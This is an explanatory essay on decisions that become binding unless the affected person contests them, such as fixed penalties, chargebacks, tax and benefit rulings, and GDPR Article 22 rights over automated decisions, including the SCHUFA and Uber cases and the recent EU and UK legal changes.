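# AI decisions that bind only if the affected person does not contest them

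## What happens when nobody objects: fixed penalties, chargebacks, tax and benefit rulings

An accept-or-contest decision becomes final unless the person it concerns objects within a set time. Tax assessments, parking charges, card payments and rulings on welfare benefits work this way in many countries. The system is cheap to run because an authority or company can issue millions of decisions and spend staff time only on the disputed ones. Objections matter more as software makes more of the decisions, since an objection is often what first leads a person to look at the individual case. AI ethics guidelines have come to treat the right to object as a safeguard in itself. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) notes that Australia's government made "contestability" one of the eight core principles of its AI ethics framework. How much protection the right gives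 depends largely on why people stay silent, since some agree with the decision while others never got the letter or could not face the paperwork.

A speeding penalty in Britain goes through five steps: decision, notice, time limits, response and review. A camera records a car above the limit and the police decide to act on it. A warning of prosecution follows within 14 days, with a form on which the recipient must name the driver. The recipient has 28 days to return the form, and once the police have offered a fixed penalty, the driver has at least another 28 days to take it. The driver accepts, objects or stays silent. If the driver pleads not guilty, a court reviews the case. According to the government's guidance, *Speeding penalties*, the fixed penalty is £100 and three points on the driving licence, while a court can fine the driver up to £1,000, or £2,500 for speeding on a motorway.

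Tax, welfare and card payment cases go through the same five steps (decision, notice, time limit, silence or objection, review), so the same terms can describe all three. The *affected party* is the person or firm whose money, rights or access the decision changes. A *contest* is any formal objection, whether it is called an appeal, a dispute or a request for review. The *burden of contesting* is the time, money and knowledge an objection requires, the stress it causes and the risk of a worse result.

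Three rates are easy to confuse in such a system. The *contest rate* is the share of adverse decisions (those that go against the affected party) that are contested. The *overturn rate* is the share of contested decisions that reviewers reverse in whole or part. The *error rate* is the share of all adverse decisions that are wrong under the rules that govern them. Suppose an authority issues 1,000 penalties, of which 100 are wrong. Fifty people contest, including 20 whose penalties are wrong, and reviewers reverse exactly those 20. The contest rate is 5%, the overturn rate 40% and the error rate 10%. The other 80 wrong penalties are *silent errors*, wrong decisions that nobody contested.

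The authority can calculate only the first two rates from its own files. Their product shows that the error rate is at least 2%, as long as reviewers reverse only wrong decisions. The files would look the same whether the uncontested decisions contained no errors or 500. The authority also cannot assume that people who do not object are satisfied with the decision. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes a survey of 519 social media users about the removal of their posts. Of these, 230 had appealed and 245 had chosen not to, and some of those 245 said they did not know how to appeal or did not expect an answer.

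### Fire alarms and police patrols

Political scientists have terms for this problem. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways the US Congress oversees federal agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress on its own initiative "examines a sample of executive-agency activities" to find and remedy violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine agency decisions, accuse an agency of departing from Congress's goals and seek a remedy. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) still organises its introduction to oversight partly around these two methods, and gives the yearly round of budget hearings as an example of a patrol.

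The argument for alarms is that outsiders with a stake in the matter can watch more activities, and in more depth, than a legislature could by itself, which lets legislators concentrate on known problems. But somebody has to pull the alarm, and what a legislature learns depends on how hard that is. The manual's example is the 2014 scandal over waiting times at hospitals for US veterans. Congress investigated and passed new legislation only after journalists and an inspector general had exposed the waiting lists, and by then veterans on those lists had died.

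An accept-or-contest decision relies on a very restricted form of what McCubbins and Schwartz call fire-alarm oversight. In their model, an interest group can complain about a whole programme. Here, usually only the affected party can object, only to their own decision, and only for a few weeks. Lyons and colleagues argue that a right to contest algorithmic decisions leads to the review of individual decisions but may never expose a systemic fault, such as bias against one group. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised unlawful welfare debts by averaging people's incomes, is the best-known case of individual objections failing to stop a systematic error. Lyons and colleagues suggest that an auditing programme may be better at finding such faults. A *random audit*, the counterpart of McCubbins and Schwartz's police patrol, re-checks decisions drawn by lot, whether or not anyone objected.

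Alarms differ a good deal in how they work, though, and the legal effect of silence differs most of all.

### Fixed penalties

A speeding penalty is an offer, and a driver who does nothing has not accepted it. Under the *Road Traffic Offenders Act 1988*, the police may send the alleged offender a "conditional offer", which must describe the alleged offence, give the amount and state that no proceedings can begin for 28 days. A driver who pays and gives the required identification details within that time cannot then be convicted of the offence. Lincolnshire Police, for example, have used a form with three options (an educational course, the fixed penalty or a court hearing) and a warning in capitals that the case will go to the magistrates' court if the driver does not choose one within 28 days.

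A driver who ignores a conditional offer of a fixed penalty is prosecuted, and the penalty does not become final. The offer is therefore, strictly, the reverse of a decision that binds unless contested. The state must still prove the offence to the criminal standard, and the driver owes nothing until it does. This protection is weaker in practice than on paper. In England and Wales, a single magistrate can decide such a case on the documents alone, and a driver who does not reply to the written charge within 21 days can be convicted in their absence, without anyone testing the camera's record for the defence. A driver who never knew of the case can have it reopened by making a formal declaration.

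An objection also changes who looks at the file. Under the Crown Prosecution Service's *Road Traffic* guidance, certain minor offences stay with the police until the defendant pleads not guilty, when they pass to the service, which is independent of the police. A driver who accepts the penalty gives up that independent review. Accepting also has consequences beyond the £100, because the law treats the points on the driving record as if a court had convicted the driver. Under a limit set by Parliament, if the driver's existing points mean that a conviction would make them liable to disqualification, the authorities must return the money, and the offer no longer protects the driver from proceedings.

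In England, a council issues a penalty charge notice when a civil enforcement officer or camera operator decides that a car broke the parking rules. The owner can challenge it informally. If nobody has paid or successfully challenged the charge after 28 days, the council can send a "notice to owner". The owner then has another 28 days to make formal representations and, if the council rejects these, can appeal to an independent tribunal for free. The council has to prove the contravention on the balance of probabilities, and the owner need not pay while the challenge is running.

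If the owner does not respond, the charge becomes a debt. The council adds 50%, and if the owner still does not pay, it registers the amount at a county court centre that processes such debts in bulk. It can then send enforcement agents. No judge considers whether the car was wrongly parked. An owner who did not receive the notice can file a statement saying so, which returns the case to an earlier stage, but may not learn of the debt until the agents visit.

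Then there is the discount. A motorist who pays within 14 days normally pays half. This rewards early payment, and it also puts a price on objecting, which a little algebra makes visible. Let *F* be the full charge, *p* the motorist's chance of winning and *k* every other cost of contesting, put in money. Paying early costs *F*/2. Contesting costs *k* + (1 − *p*)*F* on average, if losing means the full charge. Contesting is cheaper only when

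*p* > 1/2 + *k*/*F*.

If challenging a penalty means losing the 50% discount for early payment, a motorist needs a better than even chance of winning to make a challenge worthwhile, even if it takes no effort. If the charge is £70 and the motorist values the effort at £10, the threshold is 64%. Government guidance therefore encourages English councils to offer the same discount again after rejecting a challenge made within the 14-day discount period. Because the motorist no longer loses the discount by challenging, the threshold falls to 2*k*/*F*, where *k* is the value of the effort and *F* is the full charge. In the same example, that is 29%.

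The same problem is worse for speeding. A driver who expects a conviction to cost £500 in fine, surcharge and prosecution costs needs a chance of acquittal above 80% for court to be cheaper than paying the fixed penalty, even if the lawyer is free and the driver puts no value on the day lost. Many drivers with a reasonable defence will therefore pay, and the records don't distinguish them from drivers who were plainly speeding.

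### Card payments

A card payment stands unless the cardholder disputes it. If the cardholder does, the resulting reversal, called a *chargeback*, stands unless the merchant responds. A chargeback also involves the cardholder's bank (the issuer), the merchant's bank (the acquirer) and a network such as Visa or Mastercard, whose rules bind both banks.

The cardholder's notice is usually just a line on a statement. In the United States, the Fair Credit Billing Act gives credit card holders 60 days from the first bill containing an error to write to the issuer, and the card networks' rules commonly allow around 120 days. While the issuer investigates, the cardholder may withhold the disputed amount. Once the time has run out, a cardholder who does not read statements has accepted every payment on them, including fraudulent ones.

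If the cardholder does complain, the issuer assigns the dispute a reason code, such as fraud, goods that never arrived or goods not as described, and sends it through the network. The acquirer usually takes the money out of the merchant's account straight away. The merchant then has a few weeks to respond with evidence, such as a delivery record, a signed receipt or a log of how the buyer confirmed their identity. A merchant that doesn't respond loses by default, even if the complaint is false. If the merchant responds, the issuer can drop the dispute or continue it. The network arbitrates any dispute that is still unresolved and charges the loser a fee that can reach several hundred dollars.

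A cardholder can open a dispute with a few taps in a banking app, but the merchant has to assemble a file to contest it. By then the merchant has already lost the money and typically owes its bank a handling fee. The card networks also penalise merchants whose ratio of disputes to sales is above a threshold, and a dispute can count towards that ratio even if the merchant later wins it. For a £15 order, it is often sensible to let the chargeback stand.

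Some cardholders exploit the chargeback process. In "friendly fraud", or first-party misuse, the buyer disputes a payment even though they received the goods or a member of their household placed the order. Some of these buyers are confused, because the shop's name on a card statement may be very different from the name on its storefront. An honest mistake and a theft look alike to the merchant. In 2023 Visa introduced a rule that lets merchants fight certain fraud claims by showing at least two earlier payments by the same customer that the customer never disputed as fraud. These payments must be more than 120 days old and match the disputed one on details such as the device or internet address. The rule treats the customer's past silence as evidence, which is more reasonable if the customer checks their statements.

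Public figures on chargebacks are weaker than those on tax. Many of the published merchant win rates come from companies that sell chargeback services, whose clients have already decided to fight. Even an accurate win rate covers only the disputes that merchants answer. Suppose merchants answer 40 of 100 chargebacks and win 20. The win rate is 50% and merchants recover the money in 20% of all cases, but neither number measures how many of the 60 unanswered claims were false. Disputes over purchases by *AI agents*, AI systems that take actions such as buying, refunding or blocking by themselves rather than only advising, will go through the same process and raise the further question of what the cardholder authorised.

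### Tax assessments without an official

Since 2017, German tax offices have been able to issue an assessment that no official has looked at. The federal Fiscal Code permits this when nothing in the case gives a reason for an official to handle it, and a risk management system sorts the cases. The *Leistungsbilanz 2024*, the annual account of Baden-Württemberg's tax offices by the state's finance ministry (Finanzministerium), puts the fully automated share of income tax cases at 12.61% in 2022, 12.88% in 2023 and 15.93% in 2024, or roughly 750,000 of about 4.69 million cases in the last year. A document of the state parliament, the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, gives 18% for 2025 and adds that no AI application triggers the automated handling. Such an assessment is still a *solely automated decision* in data protection law, meaning one that a system takes without meaningful human involvement.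 Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts these decisions and, where it allows them, generally gives the affected person a right to contest them.

In Germany, a taxpayer has one month to object to a tax assessment. If the assessment is posted within the country, the month starts on the fourth day after posting, when the letter is presumed delivered. If the assessment lacks proper instructions on how to object, the taxpayer has a year. After the deadline, the assessment binds both sides even if it is wrong. The tax office can then reopen it only on grounds listed in law, which include its own obvious slips and new facts that the taxpayer failed to mention earlier through no gross fault.

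Objecting is free and needs no lawyer. The office must then re-examine the whole case. Broadly, it must establish the facts that raise the tax, and the taxpayer must establish those that lower it. The office can increase the tax as a result, but it must warn the taxpayer first, and the taxpayer can then withdraw the objection and, as a rule, keep the original assessment. That warning removes much of the risk that keeps British drivers out of court. The bill stays due unless the office or a court suspends it, and a taxpayer who wins a suspension but then loses the case owes interest.

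Germans use the objection procedure a lot. OFD Hessen's *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026), the annual report of the tax administration in the state of Hesse, counts 331,755 objections settled in the year. That figure alone doesn't measure error, because it covers every outcome, including withdrawals, and many German objections are filed only to hold an assessment open while a court decides a test case.

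The Fiscal Code goes further than most of the other designs by requiring the risk management system to select a sufficient number of cases at random for full examination by officials, so oversight does not depend only on people objecting. It also forbids publishing details of the system where that could endanger uniform and lawful taxation, which limits outsiders' ability to check how well these examinations work.

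A further step would move the taxpayer's part earlier, from objecting to an assessment to approving a return. heise online's *Survey*, a report on a poll from August and September 2025, found that 51% of taxpayers wanted the tax office to fill in the form from data it already holds, so that they only have to approve it. Among people aged 16 to 29, the share was 62%. The tax office in Kassel, in Hesse, has been piloting this approach. It would save a great deal of work, but busy people would have to notice any errors in the office's data.

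### The American "math error" notice

To raise someone's income tax, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) ordinarily sends a notice of deficiency. The taxpayer then has 90 days to petition the Tax Court (150 if the notice is addressed abroad), and the IRS generally cannot collect until that process ends. Section 6213 of the tax code, *Restrictions applicable to deficiencies; petition to Tax Court*, makes an exception for mathematical and clerical errors. The IRS can add the tax for these errors immediately and send a notice afterwards, and that notice gives no right to petition the Tax Court.

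The exception for "math errors" covers much more than arithmetic. The statute lists 22 categories, including addition mistakes and missing vehicle identification numbers. Under one, the IRS may treat a parent's claim to a tax credit for a child as an error because a federal register of child support orders lists that parent as not having custody. If the register is out of date, the IRS may treat a valid claim as a "math error".

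A taxpayer who does not respond within 60 days faces a final assessment and has generally lost the chance to challenge it in the Tax Court, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), an independent body within the IRS that represents taxpayers' interests. Usually the only remaining option is to pay, claim a refund and perhaps sue for it. The rules are unusually generous to a taxpayer who objects in time. Anyone who asks the IRS within the 60 days to cancel, or "abate", the extra tax gets the cancellation automatically, without having to provide proof at that stage. The statute also bars levies and court collection while the 60 days run. If the IRS still thinks the tax is due, it has to start again through the slow procedure, and it may audit the taxpayer, which gives nervous taxpayers some reason not to object.

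A right this easy to use protects people only if they know about it. In the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *A Win for Taxpayers* (2025), the National Taxpayer Advocate, who heads the service, complained that notices often gave generic descriptions, that some listed several possible mistakes without indicating which applied, and that some left out the 60-day deadline. The article put the usual number of notices at several million a year, though the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2026) later wrote of over a million.

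U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119–39* (2025) sets new requirements for the notices that the IRS sends after November 25, 2026, a year after the law's enactment. The IRS must identify the specific error, rather than list possible ones, and the exact line of the return where it occurs. It must also itemise the changes it has made and print the deadline in bold 14-point type beside the taxpayer's address. The law also requires procedures for requesting abatement in writing, electronically, by telephone or in person. Requesting it in person may be hard, because the Taxpayer Advocate Service found that 42 of the 353 IRS walk-in centres were fully staffed in April 2026.

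More unusually, the law requires the Treasury, by May 2027, to start sending a trial batch of the notices by certified or registered mail, and then to report to Congress on how this changed taxpayers' responses and the number of abatements. If these letters lead to many more successful abatement requests, some of the people who had not responded earlier had missed the letter or not understood what it was.

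Objecting in time does not always protect the taxpayer. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, IRS delays in reviewing replies to math error notices can lead to incorrect adjustments and collection action. It also warns that people who promptly contest a rejected refund claim can lose a valid refund while waiting for an answer. They have two years after the rejection to sue or receive the money, and asking the IRS to reconsider does not extend that deadline. The IRS sent about 637,000 such rejections in the 2025 fiscal year, and its appeals office took 337 days on average to resolve a case, nearly half of the two years. The taxpayer and the IRS can agree to extend the period, but many taxpayers and some IRS employees do not know the form for doing so exists.

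### A British benefit decision

Claimants of British benefits such as Universal Credit or Personal Independence Payment have to object twice to get an independent review. The Department for Work and Pensions makes the decision and sends it by letter or through an online account. The claimant normally has one month to ask for a "mandatory reconsideration", in which another official of the same department looks at the decision again. The department can accept a late request, up to 13 months after the decision, if there is a good reason for the delay. Most claimants can appeal to a tribunal only after they receive the result, again within a month. Both stages are free.

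A claimant is therefore bound if they never ask for reconsideration, or if they ask, lose and go no further. In either case, the department can still correct its own official errors at any time. Drop-out after reconsideration is hard to interpret, since some people stop because the second official has explained the decision well, and others because they are ill and have now been refused twice.

A claimant must show that they meet the conditions for a new award, but the department must show grounds for cutting an existing one. The decision usually stays in force during a challenge, so a person refused a benefit may go without the money for months and receive arrears only if they win. The official or tribunal can also reduce an award, so someone who received part of what they asked for may leave a wrong decision alone.

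The designs compare as follows.

| Design | Who or what decides | Time to respond | Effect of silence | Who must prove | While the contest runs | Cost of losing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding offer (UK) | Camera and police | 28 days to accept | Prosecution | Prosecutor | No penalty yet | Fine up to £1,000 (£2,500 on a motorway), plus costs |
| Council parking charge (England) | Officer or camera operator | 28 days from the notice to owner | Charge rises by half and becomes a debt | Council | No payment due | Full charge instead of half |
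| Card payment, cardholder's side | Merchant charges the card | 60 days under US credit card law, often about 120 under network rules | Payment stands | Mostly the merchant | US credit card holder may withhold the amount | Payment stands |
| Chargeback, merchant's side | Cardholder's bank | A few weeks | Merchant loses the money | Merchant | Money has already left the account | Fees, and a higher dispute count |
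| Income tax assessment (Germany) | Software or official | One month | Assessment binds, even if wrong | Office for facts that raise the tax, taxpayer for those that lower it | Tax stays due unless suspended | Interest after a suspension; a higher tax only after a warning |
| Math error notice (US) | IRS, largely by automated checks | 60 days | Assessment final, Tax Court generally closed | Nobody at first: a request cancels the tax | No levy or court collection during the 60 days | New assessment by the slow route, possibly an audit |
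| Benefit decision (UK) | Department for Work and Pensions | One month, twice | Decision stands | Claimant on a new claim, department on a cut | Decision usually applies | Award can fall |

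## The legal right to contest an automated decision

Parking law, tax law and the card networks' rules each give people a way to object. European data protection law adds a general right that applies whenever software alone makes an important decision about a person, whether for a tax office, a bank or a taxi app. An early version dates from January 1978, when France barred courts from resting decisions that assess someone's behaviour solely on automated processing, as Rijo (2026) recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making*. An EU directive of 1995 turned this into a broader right, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, kept it as Article 22.

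Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and that change a person's legal position or affect them to a similar degree. Refusing a welfare benefit or cancelling a contract changes a legal position. A "similar degree" is harder to define, but the GDPR's preamble gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human involvement. Choosing which advert to show someone usually does not affect them enough to qualify.

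A German income tax assessment that no official has looked at meets all three conditions of Article 22. A chargeback may be just as automatic but still fall outside the article, because the GDPR protects only human beings and the merchant is often a company.

Most disputes are about the word "solely". The EU's data protection authorities wrote in 2017 guidelines that human involvement must be meaningful and not "a token review", so a decision still falls under Article 22 if a clerk approves every score. If someone does weigh the case, the article no longer applies, and the affected person loses the right to contest and must rely on whatever appeal the law of that sector provides. This gives companies a reason to involve a human reviewer without giving them any particular reason to choose a good one.

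### A ban with exceptions

Article 22 allows a solely automated decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity, need explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

Under Article 22(3), an organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person get a human to intervene, express their point of view and contest the decision. If the organisation relies on a law, that law must provide its own safeguards, as German tax law does by giving people one month to object.

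The safeguards apply after the software has decided. Under the GDPR, a rejected borrower can write to the lender, which has a month to report what it has done about the request, or up to three months if the case is complex. Article 22 sets no deadline for objecting, does not suspend the decision while an objection is pending, and gives the human reviewer no standard to apply. Unlike a German taxpayer, the borrower therefore does not know how long they have to object or how thorough the review will be.

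Article 22 gives people a "right not to be subject to" solely automated decisions, and lawyers long disagreed about whether this is a right that people must invoke or a ban. Suppose a lender's software rejects 10,000 loan applications, none of the exceptions applies, and 100 of the applicants object. If people must invoke the right, the lender must give those 100 a human decision and the other 9,900 rejections stand, which is an accept-or-contest design. If Article 22 is a ban, all 10,000 rejections break the law from the start, and a regulator can act even if nobody has complained.

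The data protection authorities read Article 22(1) of the GDPR as a ban. The Court of Justice of the EU agreed in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, describing a prohibition in principle that the person does not have to invoke. A solely automated decision therefore binds a person who does not contest it only if one of the exceptions applies. So much of the current lawmaking concerns these exceptions because their breadth determines how many automated decisions bind people who do not object.

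### Credit scores and the right to reasons

A woman whom a lender had turned down asked SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, for the data behind her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and an outline of its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision, since SCHUFA only supplied the score. But the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so under SCHUFA's argument, the firm responsible for the result could not explain it.

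On 7 December 2023 the Court closed that gap in case C-634/21, holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. The bureau then needs one of the exceptions and must give the borrower any safeguards that come with it. A lender can still argue that the score was only one factor among several.

The Court has also reasoned that people cannot make much use of the right to contest a decision if they do not know the reasons for it. In case C-203/22, an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The GDPR entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". On 27 February 2025, the Court ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to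 the customer's data, in terms the customer can follow. A formula alone is not enough, but it may be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must submit the material to the authority or court, which weighs the claim.

Regulators and courts have since applied these judgments. In May 2025, an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation, according to Rijo. The trade news site PPC Land lists a November 2025 German court order requiring SCHUFA to explain individual scores, and an August 2026 ruling in Berlin against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

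Even so, people normally have to request an explanation separately. A rejected borrower first has to suspect that software made the decision, then ask for the reasons, then object, and many people will not get past the first step. In research that the Dutch data protection authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention.

### Uber's drivers

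The largest fine so far for automated decisions resulted from a complaint by taxi drivers. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software monitored how its drivers in Europe drove and how customers rated them. It suspended the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud, such as taking detours to inflate fares or accepting trips they did not intend to complete. Low ratings could also lead to suspension and, according to the regulator, to permanent removal. Drivers without an account could not earn money through the app.

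In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained about Uber to the CNIL, the French data protection authority, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. It extended the complaint in 2021. The case went to the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists the three resulting fines. The Dutch authority fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers, and €290 million in July 2024 for sending their data outside the EU. The third fine, of €824,990,000, was for automated decisions. These were temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent deactivations for low ratings, in which the authority found no human involvement.

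The decision is dated 17 August 2026 and became public on 21 August. The authority also found that Uber had not adequately told drivers that software was making these decisions. It says Uber has since stopped the practice. PPC Land calculates that the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover, a little under half of the 4% maximum.

Uber rejects the decision. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber said that its policies include human reviews and that drivers can dispute a suspension. It also said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. It called the fine disproportionate because so few drivers were affected, with 126 deactivated in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Uber said it would appeal, and PPC Land reports that it has.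 Its appeals against the 2023 and 2024 fines are still pending.

The point about disputes in effect defends the accept-or-contest design, in which the software acts first and a driver who thinks it made a mistake can object. Under a ban this is not enough, because a way to object is one of the safeguards a permitted automated decision must have, and offering it does not make a decision permitted. Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said a human being should have looked at the decisions first. That order also matters in practice because, if suspensions were as brief as Uber says, many would have ended before anyone answered an objection, and the driver would have lost the income either way.

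Uber's point about numbers is harder to judge. The 126 drivers were those removed for low ratings in a single year, so the figure excludes everyone suspended for suspected fraud, and the authority has published no total. Getting a ruling took six years, an organisation willing to act for the drivers, and a group large enough to reveal a pattern. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped the drivers obtain their data, is now preparing a class action to seek compensation.

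### The law in late 2026

Article 22, the provision behind the Uber fine, may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. PPC Land describes its version of Article 22 as a list of conditions for automated decisions in place of an individual right. The Commission also wanted to settle what "necessary" means in the contract exception. Under its wording, a company could decide by software alone even if a human could have made the same decision. On a strict reading of the current text, the fact that a human could make the decision is a reason to think automation unnecessary. The proposal would remove that objection and bring many more decisions within the exception, where they bind unless somebody contests them.

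The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, first produced a compromise text that seemed to drop the changes to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of digital rights groups, welcomed that text in March 2026. Some of the changes returned in a later compromise of 21 May, the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). It describes Article 22 as a right again, but its explanatory notes still appear to let a company use software alone where a human could have decided. They add that a company with several equally effective automated methods should pick the least intrusive one. If that approach survives, the ban will apply to fewer decisions even though its wording stays the same.

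Member states' ambassadors agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, two weeks after failing to agree on an earlier draft. White's summary, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, covers the definition of personal data, biometric checks and AI training, but not automated decisions, so the May text is the clearest available guide to the Council's thinking on Article 22. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) explains that negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament has a position, and that its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Until the two sides agree, the existing Article 22 applies.

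The United Kingdom has already made the change that the EU is debating. On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. British organisations no longer need a contract, consent or a specific law before letting software make a significant decision, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data. They must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards are much like the EU's, but in Britain they now apply to most automated decisions instead of only to the exceptions to a ban. A British lender that rejects 10,000 people by software and offers all of them a proper way to object may have complied with the law, even if only 100 use it.

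The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a gig worker's account. The platform must also give the worker written reasons and, if asked for a review, respond within two weeks. The directive covers the self-employed as well as employees. Under these rules, a suspension like the one Uber's software imposed would be unlawful even if the driver never objected.

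The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation but leaves contesting to other laws. Article 86 covers decisions based on AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those used for credit scoring, hiring and welfare eligibility. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask for a clear account of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right applies even when a human made the final decision.

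It is less clear whether people can use Article 86 yet. The original start date was 2 August 2026. CADE Project's *EU Council agrees position to simplify implementation of AI rules* reports that in March 2026 member states backed delaying the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Council gave the amendments final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Article 86 is in a different part of the Act from the duties on high-risk systems, so a delay to those duties need not delay it. But a company could argue that nobody can invoke a right about high-risk systems before the rules that define them apply.

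American law on this subject comes mostly from the states. California's privacy regulator finalised rules on automated decision-making technology in July 2025, and companies must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover decisions on matters such as lending, housing, jobs and health care. Companies must give notice beforehand and generally let people opt out. A company can withhold the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. Many companies will presumably prefer the appeal, since they then have to review only the decisions that people contest.

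Colorado is still writing rules under its Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Act, and its Department of Law published an interim draft on 6 October 2026. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who filed a comment on the draft, argues in Contestability's *Making review rights usable* (2026) that disclosing the kind of data used helps little. An applicant who learns that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing to check, but one who learns that the system counted four months of relevant experience against a requirement of twelve can look for the missing eight. Thornhill also asks for protection against avoidable harm while a review is pending, which Article 22 does not provide either.

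### Individual rights or audits

All these laws are based on the assumption that giving people a way to object is worthwhile, but legal scholars disagree about how much it achieves. Defenders argue from the rule of law that a person seriously affected by a decision should be able to challenge it, whoever or whatever made it. They think automation strengthens the case, because machine-learning systems are hard to inspect and people tend to trust a machine's answer too readily. They answer the objection that companies cannot handle so many disputes by pointing to some that already do. American credit card issuers have processed billing disputes under a federal statute for decades, and online platforms handle copyright complaints in bulk.

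The legal scholar Aziz Huq argues against relying on this kind of appeal in Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*. One reason he gives is that adding human judgment to even a simple statistical tool tends to produce more mistakes, according to research going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954. That research only partly supports him, because it mostly compares human predictions with statistical ones, and someone who appeals may bring facts that the software never had, such as a receipt for a debt already paid.

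Huq's example is Michigan's MiDAS system, which looked for fraud in unemployment claims. It flagged 40,195 claims between 2013 and 2015, and about 85% of those flags were false. Human staff working with the system over the same period were wrong about 44% of the time. Huq takes these error rates as a sign that the whole approach to detecting fraud was faulty, which seems right, but the humans were still wrong far less often than the machine.

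Huq's other reason is that families with money and education are more likely to contest an exam grade, so the appeals are not a fair sample of the errors. Some of these families will contest correct grades, and reviewers will sometimes raise them. Suppose an algorithm sets 1,000 grades, of which 100 are too low. Of the students whose grades are too low, 20 appeal and 15 get a correction. Another 60 students appeal correct grades, and reviewers wrongly raise 20 of those grades. The appeals have increased the number of wrong grades from 100 to 105. The overturn rate is 35 out of 80, or 44%, which an exam board could present as evidence that the appeals system works.

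The example is invented, and the result depends on how often reviewers raise correct grades. If they had raised only ten, the number of wrong grades would have fallen to 95. In both versions, 85 of the 100 wronged students still have the wrong grade, and if Huq is right, they will tend to be the poorer ones.

He therefore proposes a right to a well-calibrated instrument instead. A challenger could argue that the algorithm works badly or that its errors fall mainly on vulnerable groups, and the designer would have to justify it by comparison with the best technology available. Individual complaints give a partial and possibly distorted picture, so a mandatory audit or an ombudsman would enforce this right, and random audits fit the proposal well.

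I think Huq is right that an authority should not judge its software by the objections it receives. His argument is weaker as a reason to deny people an appeal. An audit might find that 10% of loan refusals are wrong and lead the bank to fix its model next year, but that does not help an applicant who needs the loan now. Nor does an audit require the bank to listen to that applicant. The GDPR tries to combine individual rights with impact assessments and regulators. The Uber case involved both approaches, since drivers complained and an authority then examined the system as a whole.

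Other proposals rely less on appeals. *The right to human decision*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, distinguishes a right to contest an AI decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out in favour of a human, and a right to keep machines out of some decisions. The African Union, Canada, China, the EU and the United States are among those that have endorsed some form of such a right. Contesting and opting out require the person to act, so Huq's worry about unequal resources applies to both. Keeping machines out, as the Platform Work Directive does for account terminations, protects drivers who would never have complained. It is also the most expensive option, and it will produce more errors where software is more accurate than people.

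Every version needs a way to tell human decisions from AI ones, which the paper argues is already difficult and will become harder as people and AI systems decide together. A loan officer who reads an AI-written summary of an application and takes two minutes to agree with a recommendation to refuse it has formally made a human decision. Whether the applicant has a right to contest it under Article 22 depends on how much the officer's review contributed to the decision, and the applicant is unlikely to know how short that review was.

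## When would only the wronged object? The economic model

A right to contest works best if everyone with a wrong decision uses it and nobody else does. The authority could then leave uncontested decisions alone, and its contest rate would equal its error rate. Economists have worked out when this would happen for court appeals. Their reasoning also applies to parking charges and automated loan refusals, which, like court judgments, stand unless the affected person contests them.

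Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argued that losing litigants often have information about a mistake that the court lacks. A motorist, for instance, knows whether she had already sold the car. Letting the losers decide whether to appeal uses that knowledge cheaply, because the higher court hears only the cases they bring. Making the first decision more accurate would cost money in every case, including those the court would get right anyway.

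### A cost that keeps the others out

Shavell's *Reply to a Comment* (1996) has a compact version of the argument. Let *Rc* be what a person can expect to gain by contesting a wrong decision, *Rn* what they can expect to gain by contesting a right one, and *c* the cost of contesting, put in money. Only people with wrong decisions contest if

*Rc* > *c* > *Rn*.

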